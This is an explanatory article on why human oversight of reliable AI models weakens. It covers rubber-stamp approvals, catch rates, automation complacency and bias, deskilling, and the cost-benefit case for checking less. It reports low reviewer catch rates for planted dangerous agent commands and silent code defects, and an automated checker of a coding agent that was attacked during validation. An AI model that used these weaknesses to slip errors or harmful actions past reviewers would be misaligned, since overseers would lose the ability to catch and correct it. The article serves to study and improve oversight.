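# Complacent oversight of reliable AI models: why checking weakens when a model performs well, and what keeps it effective

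## What model oversight is and when an approval carries no information

Model oversight is the checking that people do on a model whose output other people will act on. A model turns input data into an estimate, a decision or some other output. It may be a statistical formula that estimates whether a borrower will repay, or a generative AI program that writes software and runs it. The people overseeing a model are supposed to catch its mistakes, but they tend to look less closely the longer it has been right. They keep approving its output because that is part of their job, so an outsider who sees only the approvals can't easily tell whether anyone is still checking.

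A case from American health insurance illustrates the difficulty. In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm owned by NaviHealth compared her with similar patients and estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate when he or she asserted that Walter no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress herself. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news outlet STAT reconstructed the case in 2023, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth told them that it bases coverage decisions on the criteria of Medicare, the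 public insurance programme for older people, and does not use the tool to make them.

So a medical director did review the case, at least formally, but the signature doesn't show whether the review added anything to the algorithm's estimate.

### Validation, monitoring and output review

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, someone must be assigned to it and have the training and position in the organisation that the role requires.

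In practice, model oversight consists of activities that happen at different times and are usually done by different people. In validation, people who did not build the model review whether it is sound and fit for its use. Ongoing monitoring means measuring the model's performance repeatedly after approval. In output review, a person checks a single result or action before it takes effect.

Banks have done this the longest. The main American text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three banking regulators issued jointly in April 2026. According to its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces earlier guidance, SR 11-7, and matters most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, the developers of a credit model first test their own work, for instance on data they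 didn't use to build the model. Validators then examine the design, assumptions and data, and compare the model's output with what actually happened. According to Sudjianto and Zhang's *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), developers test first because they are well placed to find problems early, but independent people have to review their tests for the result to be objective. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner, but should then restrict its use or watch it more closely.

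Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in service, because customers, products and markets change and the model may stop fitting them. Typically the model's owners or developers do the measuring and the validators read the reports. Internal auditors assess whether the bank's validators and monitors are doing rigorous work, but don't repeat the validation. Oversight throughout is meant to provide what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who have the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed. The model's users review its output, as when a loan officer reads a credit score alongside the rest of the file before signing. The guidance contains little on output review beyond advice to supplement a model's output with other analysis.

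A company that uses AI agents, generative models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, divides the work differently. The American bank guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The vendor does much of the work that corresponds to validation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company prepared to let an automated checker approve its coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's staff and an outside firm, Apollo Research, both attacked the checker, but only the outside firm's work counts as validation in the strict sense. For monitoring, Anthropic graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where output review remains, the developer using the agent does it by allowing or refusing each command the agent proposes.

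Business transactions follow a similar pattern. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the chief AI officer of Cognizant, an IT services company, describes a rule that, for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons, people must sign off on transactions its AI agents initiate. As trust grows, the company lets agents make more decisions on their own, sometimes with a second agent selecting the transactions a person must see.

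In a bank, specialists do much of the checking separately from the daily flow of results. Oversight of agents relies far more on output review by people who are trying to finish other work. Anthropic describes them making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. This oversight therefore depends a good deal on whether their approvals carry any information.

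### What an approval can and cannot tell

Regulators have terms for approvals that carry no information. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), contrasts meaningful oversight, which improves decisions, with a "symbolic gesture". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision and really considers it. If the person simply applies the system's result, the approval is a rubber stamp, and British law treats the decision as solely automated.

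These tests concern the reviewer's role and conduct. A narrower definition, more useful for measurement, is that a rubber stamp is an approval that is about as likely when the item is wrong as when it is right. By this definition, a person can read every page carefully and still give rubber-stamp approvals, if the reading makes no difference to which items get through.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong. Reviewer A rejects exactly those 30, while Reviewer B rejects 30 at random. Since 3% of outputs are wrong, B catches an average of 0.9 wrong ones, and in about two out of five such batches B catches none.

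| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong outputs caught, on average | 30 | about 1 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs among the 970 approved | 0 | about 29 |

The approval rate is the share of all items that reviewers approve, and here it is identical. The catch rate, the share of wrong items that reviewers detect, separates the two completely. Bayes' rule shows what this means for someone who relies on the signature. If a share *w* of outputs is wrong before review, the share still wrong among the approved ones is

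*w* × P(approve | wrong) ÷ [*w* × P(approve | wrong) + (1 − *w*) × P(approve | right)].

When the two approval probabilities are equal, they cancel, leaving *w*. Of the outputs B approves, 3% are wrong, the same share as before B's review. That error rate may be acceptable, but a problem arises when someone later counts B's signature as additional evidence beyond the model's own reliability.

The catch rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, which is the share of right items that a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects half of all items at random has a catch rate of 50%, but also a false alarm rate of 50%, and their approvals carry no more information than B's. The important measure is the gap between the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory, a framework for judgements made on uncertain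 evidence, to separate sensitivity (how well a person can detect errors) from response bias (how readily that person reports one, given the same evidence). A reviewer's approval rate may fall because they object more readily, even if they are no better at detecting errors. For a similar reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading rejection and correction rates together with reviews of individual cases.

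Real reviewers mostly fall somewhere between A and B. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 3% of all outputs are wrong, the formula gives about 1.9% wrong among approved outputs. Approval then carries some information, though perhaps less than most people assume when they see an expert's signature. The catch rate also depended on the size of the mistake, from 29% for the smallest planted errors to 55% for the largest, so a single catch rate means little without a description of the errors used to measure it.

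The 97% in the example is realistic. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Better evidence comes from the company's separate experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

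Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items were wrong, so an organisation has to plant known mistakes or wait for outcomes to reveal the real ones. Waiting works less well as models improve. If a model errs once in 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who has checked 1,000 of them has most likely had no errors to catch, and their record would be the same whether they resemble A or B.

The same person can exercise judgement in some cases and rubber-stamp others. The ICO describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, which rubber-stamps the software's verdict.

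### Four causes of an empty approval

An approval can carry no information because the reviewer has stopped paying attention, has decided to save effort, lacks the skill or information to see the error, or has no power to object. Only the lapse in attention is complacency in the strict sense. These causes correspond fairly well to failures of the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets for an effective overseer: self-control, fitting intentions, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) and causal power. The match is loosest between saving effort and intentions, since a person may skip a check for respectable reasons.

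People find it hard to correct their own lapses of attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said that when busy they might not notice they were working mindlessly. Another noticed only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Telling such people to concentrate is unlikely to achieve much because they already believe they are concentrating, so the task itself has to change.

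Others in the same interviews skipped checks deliberately. They checked important work and let trivial work through, and one described examining a system's output at first, then deciding to hand the job over once it was doing well. They were judging whether checking was worth the effort, and they may have been right. The remedy is either to change what reviewers gain or lose by checking, or to agree openly that the check isn't worth making and stop collecting the signature. Sometimes reviewers have little choice. A NaviHealth case manager with 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, told Ross and Herman that handling every case properly was impossible.

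Programming skill made a clear difference in the experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after the interviews. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write small programs, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. Beginners did so in 17% of their tasks, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced programmers in 57%. The groups at either end were tiny (six and seven people), but the trend is in the expected direction. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

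Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 79% of the misses. These ratings don't show which cause was at work, because someone who has never learned to test for an awkward case may feel just as sure as someone who could have found it but stopped reading. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect. The extra time may reflect closer attention, but repairing a defect also takes time.

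A capable reviewer may still lack the information they need, or have it in an unusable form. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who read a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much. The natural remedies are training, a better-qualified reviewer or a clearer display, but a clearer display can evidently backfire.

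A reviewer may also see the error but lack the power to correct it. Ross and Herman obtained internal NaviHealth documents that set a target for case managers, the licensed clinicians who followed patients and recommended for or against further care. In 2022 they were to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the limit was 1%, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. (The targets came after Walter's case and don't explain it.) Former case managers said that pressing for longer stays put their jobs at risk. Physician reviewers above them made the formal decision, so the people who knew the patients best had little power over the outcome. UnitedHealth, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, said it was false that the company gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and a spokesperson said the target was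 one of several performance measures.

The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so more attentive or better-trained advisers would not have changed the grades.

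Asking reviewers confidentially about errors they noticed but did not reject can help to identify this cause. If they name some, they can spot errors but are deterred by what happens to people who object. Dan Leiva, a consultant whom TechTarget interviewed, says reviewers need the authority to stop the system and will use it only if they can do so without penalty.

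## How reliable automation reduces attention

Psychologists were studying lapses of attention in people who monitor machines long before generative AI. Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated control because a machine did it better than a person, and had then left a person to make sure the machine was working. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge doubted that operators would keep up even this looser check once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional countermeasure was to make operators write readings in a log, but people can copy numbers without noticing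 what they are.

Researchers now call this automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because one believes it is reliable. This definition has two problems. "Too little" presupposes a right amount of monitoring, which depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm errors do. The definition also attributes the lapse to a belief that the system is reliable, but a person may miss an error for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the system.

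### Other reasons for missing an error

Suppose a reviewer approves an invoice that a model prepared with the wrong amount. If complacency was the cause, the reviewer checked too little because they expected the model to be right, and would have caught the error if they had thought the model was unreliable.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. For example, a reviewer may see that the delivery note disagrees with the invoice and still accept the model's figure. Automation bias overlaps with complacency when the reviewer accepts the figure without opening the delivery note, and researchers use either name for that.

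The reviewer may also have missed the invoice for a reason unrelated to the model. Attention to a source on which little happens declines over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep up this kind of attention for only about half an hour. If that caused the miss, the reviewer would have caught the same invoice at the start of the session, whoever had prepared it. The vigilance decrement can affect even a fully rested person. Fatigue also builds up with time, but it comes from long work or too little sleep and would make the reviewer worse at other tasks too, such as driving home.

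Finally, wrong invoices may have been rare. People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when there are few to find, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where participants looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The study involved no automation, so someone checking the work of a very careful human clerk should have the same problem.

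These causes tend to occur together. As a model improves, its errors become rarer, its reputation rises and reviewing it gets duller. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians as least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is ending. An organisation that sees only a falling catch rate can't tell which cause is responsible. A break may help a tired reviewer, but errors will still be rare.

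### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

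After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant caught about a third of its failures, while people using one whose reliability varied caught about four in five. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

A vigilance decrement can't fully explain the results, because it should be worst when monitoring is the only task, and people with only that task did well. The rarity of failures can't fully explain them either, because the constant-reliability condition included people whose automation performed poorly throughout, which gave them plenty of failures to find. Plausibly, people with other work to do settle on how much to check, and nothing prompts them to revise it while the automation behaves as before. If so, developers who approve an AI agent's commands while working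 on their own projects are in much the same position as the people in the simulator.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, that training and instructions did not prevent it, and that it occurred in teams as well as individuals. They explain that both problems depend largely on attention. Expertise helps people draw better conclusions from what they look at, but an expert with several tasks must still choose which to look at.

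More recent evidence suggests that experience helps, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the errors. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the system was also much less reliable than the models that make complacency hardest to avoid.

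### Whether complacency explains anything

The flight simulation measured missed failures, and the researchers inferred complacency from them. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized this kind of inference as circular in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). An investigator says a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, but the only evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the fault. Complacency is then just another name for the outcome, and no observation could show that the label was wrong. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broadened their criticism to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation, which they consider ironic in Bainbridge's sense of a solution that enlarges the problem.

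Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, add that explaining errors as "complacency" blames the operator, and that designers who accept this diagnosis may fix the wrong thing. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the clinicians who read them. It reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. The harm could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the software, which excessive trust can hardly explain.

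They suggest several other reasons a reader might miss a cancer, each of which would look like complacency to someone who saw only the miss. The software produces many false marks, and examining them leaves less time for the rest of the image. Readers also find a correct mark less credible when it is surrounded by obviously false ones. Finally, readers know that the clinic can recall only so many women for further tests. If the software prompts them to recall more, they may compensate by becoming stricter about borderline cases that it hasn't marked.

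Recording what people look at best answers the objection. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 had no aid. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could measure inadequate checking directly, whether or not it led to an error.

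Over three 40-minute blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. The students had been warned that it was not perfect, and they kept checking. They opened about 94% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline over time, and saved effort only by skipping readings that were useful but not essential. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault, so it wasn't especially hard to recognise.

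Only seven of the 18 had failed to open all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one, including those that contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. This suggests that the 11 opened the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. Based on their two experiments, they distinguish this from incomplete checking and from a third possibility, noticing the contradictory information but discounting it.

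Researchers can therefore observe complacency, in the sense of incomplete checking, independently of the outcome, and the charge of circularity does not apply to studies that do so. But Dekker and Hollnagel were right that a missed error is poor evidence of complacency, since incomplete checking accounted for fewer than half of the errors in this experiment. The proportion evidently varies, because in earlier studies with a similar task, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly.

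### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues logged what the 36 participants in their programming experiment did, which allows a similar reconstruction. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible defect for the third. Silent defects passed the supplied checks, while visible defects failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

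In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, 43 ended with the defect unresolved. They went wrong at different points:

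| Where the check broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of the failures they only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. A log that recorded only whether people did extra checks would have made almost all of them look conscientious. In the five cases of unrecognised evidence, participants behaved much like the engineering students who opened the right readings and carried on.

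Complacency does not explain all 29 failures in the first two rows. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, which is a decision to save effort. Another said they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, which suggests a lack of skill.

Participants' confidence was high after most misses and, on average, only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it was almost useless as a warning. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed another, the thoroughness rating averaged almost a point higher for the one they resolved. People apparently had some idea of how much they had checked, but much less idea of whether they had checked enough.

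The researchers also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive. If it held up, it would mean that one success is enough to undo the effect of a failure. However, the groups are very small, with 12 people contributing the 24 tasks and six contributing the 11. Two more resolved defects in the smaller group would have tripled its rate. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

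Some evidence from the same experiment points the other way. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. In the second round, their checks suited the task better and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for part of the improvement, but several participants said that learning of a failure had made them more careful, and one began to suspect a trap. Learning afterwards that they had approved bad work may affect people for longer than seeing an error message, which they can deal with and forget.

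### Doctors and a failing classifier

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is harder to interpret. The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

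The physicians' accuracy with the system's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed it.

This looks like complacency, with physicians no longer listening after the system starts well, and one of the trial's two arms gives a fairly clear indication of whether it was. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen, record their own classification and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this second procedure "cognitive forcing", and the team expected it to help.

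In this own-judgement-first arm, physicians' accuracy before they saw the advice did not decline significantly over the four blocks. They were still listening, and could tell normal from abnormal sounds about as well as before. They lost accuracy after they saw the recommendation, when they changed correct answers to wrong ones. This is automation bias, in the form that Manzey and colleagues describe as discounting contradictory information. It is unknown whether physicians in the other arm stopped listening or discounted what they heard, because there is no record of what they would have answered alone.

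The own-judgement-first arm also did worse in the last block, with 52% correct against 65%. Each block had ten recordings, so the arms differed by a little over one recording per person. With 24 people in each arm, that is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, but there was no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

It is worth asking how unreasonable the physicians were. Suppose a physician alone is right 80% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make their errors independently. With only two possible answers, whenever they disagree exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the system is

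(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.192 ÷ 0.224 ≈ 86%.

A physician who trusted the stated accuracy would therefore have been sensible to defer to the system in any single disagreement, but the frequency of disagreements should have alarmed them. On the same assumptions, a physician should disagree with a 96% accurate system in about two of every ten recordings. They would disagree with a system that is always wrong whenever they were right, which is eight times in ten.

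Few of them seem to have drawn that conclusion. In the arm where physicians made their own judgement first, their confidence before seeing the advice fell over the blocks even though their accuracy didn't, so they may have been blaming themselves for the disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this tentatively, and think the published 96% may have encouraged it. The trials never showed participants the right answer, so nothing corrected the impression.

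The setting limits what the trial can show about complacency in practice. The system deteriorated within 40 recordings, so there was no long period of good performance like the one Bainbridge had in mind. The mismatched images appeared only in the block where every recommendation was wrong, so their effect can't be separated from that of the wrong recommendations. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other information to consult. The trial does show that people can pay attention, reach the right answer and then give it up, so an organisation can't assume that more attentive reviewers would have got these diagnoses right.

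### Loss of skill

Loss of skill is a separate process from complacency and takes longer to reverse. A reviewer's attention can return within moments, for instance when an error message appears, but an alert reviewer can still miss an error because they no longer know what to look for.

Bainbridge described how operators of automated process plants lose their skills. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer be good at controlling it by hand. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Yet operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

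The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It covered only examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

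The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the decline. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a search habit that might reverse quickly. A longer study that followed the same doctors after they stopped using the AI could distinguish lost skill from a change in how they search.

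Loss of skill in interpreting heart and lung sounds has been discussed more than measured. In the essay *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) expect doctors to become less proficient with a stethoscope as AI takes over the interpretation. They think doctors could counteract this by comparing the AI's output with what they hear themselves. In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, requiring an independent judgement first took extra time and did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest it might still preserve diagnostic skill, but their trial was too short to test this.

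Manzey and colleagues tested how students performed after losing the aid and found a small effect. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended repairs got better at controlling the life-support system by hand over the course of the experiment. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs got slightly worse. Because the students had used the aid for only two hours, the difference probably reflects missed practice more than lost skill. In real work the two may be hard to separate, since a junior employee who never performs a task doesn't develop the skill in the first place.

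The evidence from programming is even thinner. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting "rusty" because AI wrote everything. Experience with AI agents made no difference in the experiment, which is mildly reassuring, but a comparison at one point in time can't show whether any of the participants had been better a year earlier. Since the better programmers resolved more defects, any loss of skill should eventually reduce the catch rate.

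Better automation makes the problem worse because it gives people fewer chances to practise intervening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training the people who monitor them.

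## The argument for checking a reliable model less

Monitoring a system that rarely fails is expensive, as is training people to do it, and there is a serious argument that much of this money is wasted. A check takes a reviewer's time, and it prevents a loss only if the model has made an error and the reviewer catches it. A more reliable model makes fewer errors, so each check prevents less loss on average. Past some level of reliability, a check costs more than it saves, and people who stop checking are behaving sensibly.

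As a formula, a check is worth making when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a model prepares payments to suppliers and gets one in 1,000 wrong. An error that goes through costs the company $10,000, a reviewer catches 90% of errors, and each check takes $20 worth of the reviewer's time. The average benefit of a check is 0.001 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $9, so the company loses an average of $11 per check. If an earlier version of the model got one payment in 100 wrong, the same check was worth $90, well above its $20 cost. The break-even point is about one error in 450 payments. If the company still requires a signature on every payment once errors are rarer than that, reviewers who sign without reading save it money on average.

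Now suppose that 99 errors in 100 still cost $10,000, but the hundredth sends a very large sum to a fraudster and costs $5 million. The average loss per error rises to $59,900 and the benefit of a check to about $54, so checking pays again. About $45 of that benefit comes from catching the $5 million error, which happens once in 100,000 payments. A team that handles 100 payments a day, 250 days a year, would see one every four years on average, so the reviewers couldn't tell from daily experience which of the two calculations described their job.

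The answer is just as sensitive to the catch rate. The table includes two rates from real reviewers, 44% for the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos and 13.6% for the testers who looked for dangerous commands from Anthropic's coding agent.

| Loss per error | Catch rate | Benefit of a $20 check |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10,000 | 90% | $9 |
| $10,000, but $5 million for one error in 100 | 90% | $54 |
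| Same | 44% | $26 |
| Same | 13.6% | $8 |
| Same | 90% of ordinary errors, 20% of $5 million errors | $19 |

The reviewer in the last row is good at the job by most measures but still not worth the money. This is plausible because an expensive error can look minor, such as one wrong digit in an account number.

Using low catch rates as a reason to check less is somewhat circular. Reviewers who expect no errors review carelessly and catch fewer of them, which makes the check worth less. A company that finds its checks are worth $8 should either improve the reviewing or abolish it, and it can't tell which from the formula alone.

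### Complacent compared with what?

If some rate of checking is best, only people who check less than that are complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000. Someone with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal observer will miss things. Suppose the best policy is to glance at a gauge every ten minutes. A fault that shows for only four minutes will then go unseen six times in ten. To prove complacency, an investigator would have to show that the operator looked less often than every ten minutes. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them objecting, as Alberdi and colleagues do, that the label "complacency" blames the operator.

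*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray wanted. It assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and derives the best strategy. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the best strategy would have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what complacency should produce.

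That supports Moray, but in the same model the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, which weakens the case for checking less. The payment example is similar. With the $5 million error included, checking every payment is the best policy at one error in 100 and at one in 1,000. It stops being worth the money only when errors are rarer than about one in 2,700, so an improvement in the AI model justifies less checking only if it brings the error rate below that level.

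Some lapses look bad by any standard. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site once while trains were running, and because nothing went wrong, they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. This saved them the trouble of having the line blocked but put their lives at risk.

The track workers bore the risk themselves, but a person who reviews a model's output usually does the work of checking while someone else bears most of the loss from a missed error. If a missed error doesn't hurt the reviewer, skipping the check is rational for them even when it is very bad for the company. Customers may in turn bear the loss from the company's errors. An insurer that ends a nursing-home stay too early, for example, saves the fee while the patient suffers the harm. The loss in the formula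 has to include everyone's losses, because otherwise the formula gives the rate of checking that is best only for whoever did the calculation.

### When people make a good model worse

The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers sometimes do by replacing right answers with wrong ones. The better the model, the more right answers they can make wrong.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%, but together they are right only 55% of the time. If there are two possible answers and the aid and user make errors independently, both are right in 42% of cases, both are wrong in 12%, and they disagree in the other 46%. Always siding with the aid when they disagree would make the user right 70% of the time overall. Tossing a coin would give 65%, and picking the right side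 every time would give 88%. To end up at 55%, the user would have to pick the right side in fewer than three disagreements out of ten.

Experiments often find a milder version of this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g expresses a difference in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

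Two of the tasks they discuss, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time, illustrate the split. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. Approving or rejecting an output is a choice among fixed options, and combinations did worse on tasks of that kind (−0.27) than on tasks where participants created something such as a text or an image (0.19, not clearly different from zero).

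A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey focuses on highly reliable decision aids. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, draws on that paper. The article uses the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which it translates as "to badbetter", for making something worse by trying to improve it, and cites examples from baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. It suggests that people underestimate good systems even after seeing their accuracy figures, and that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it.

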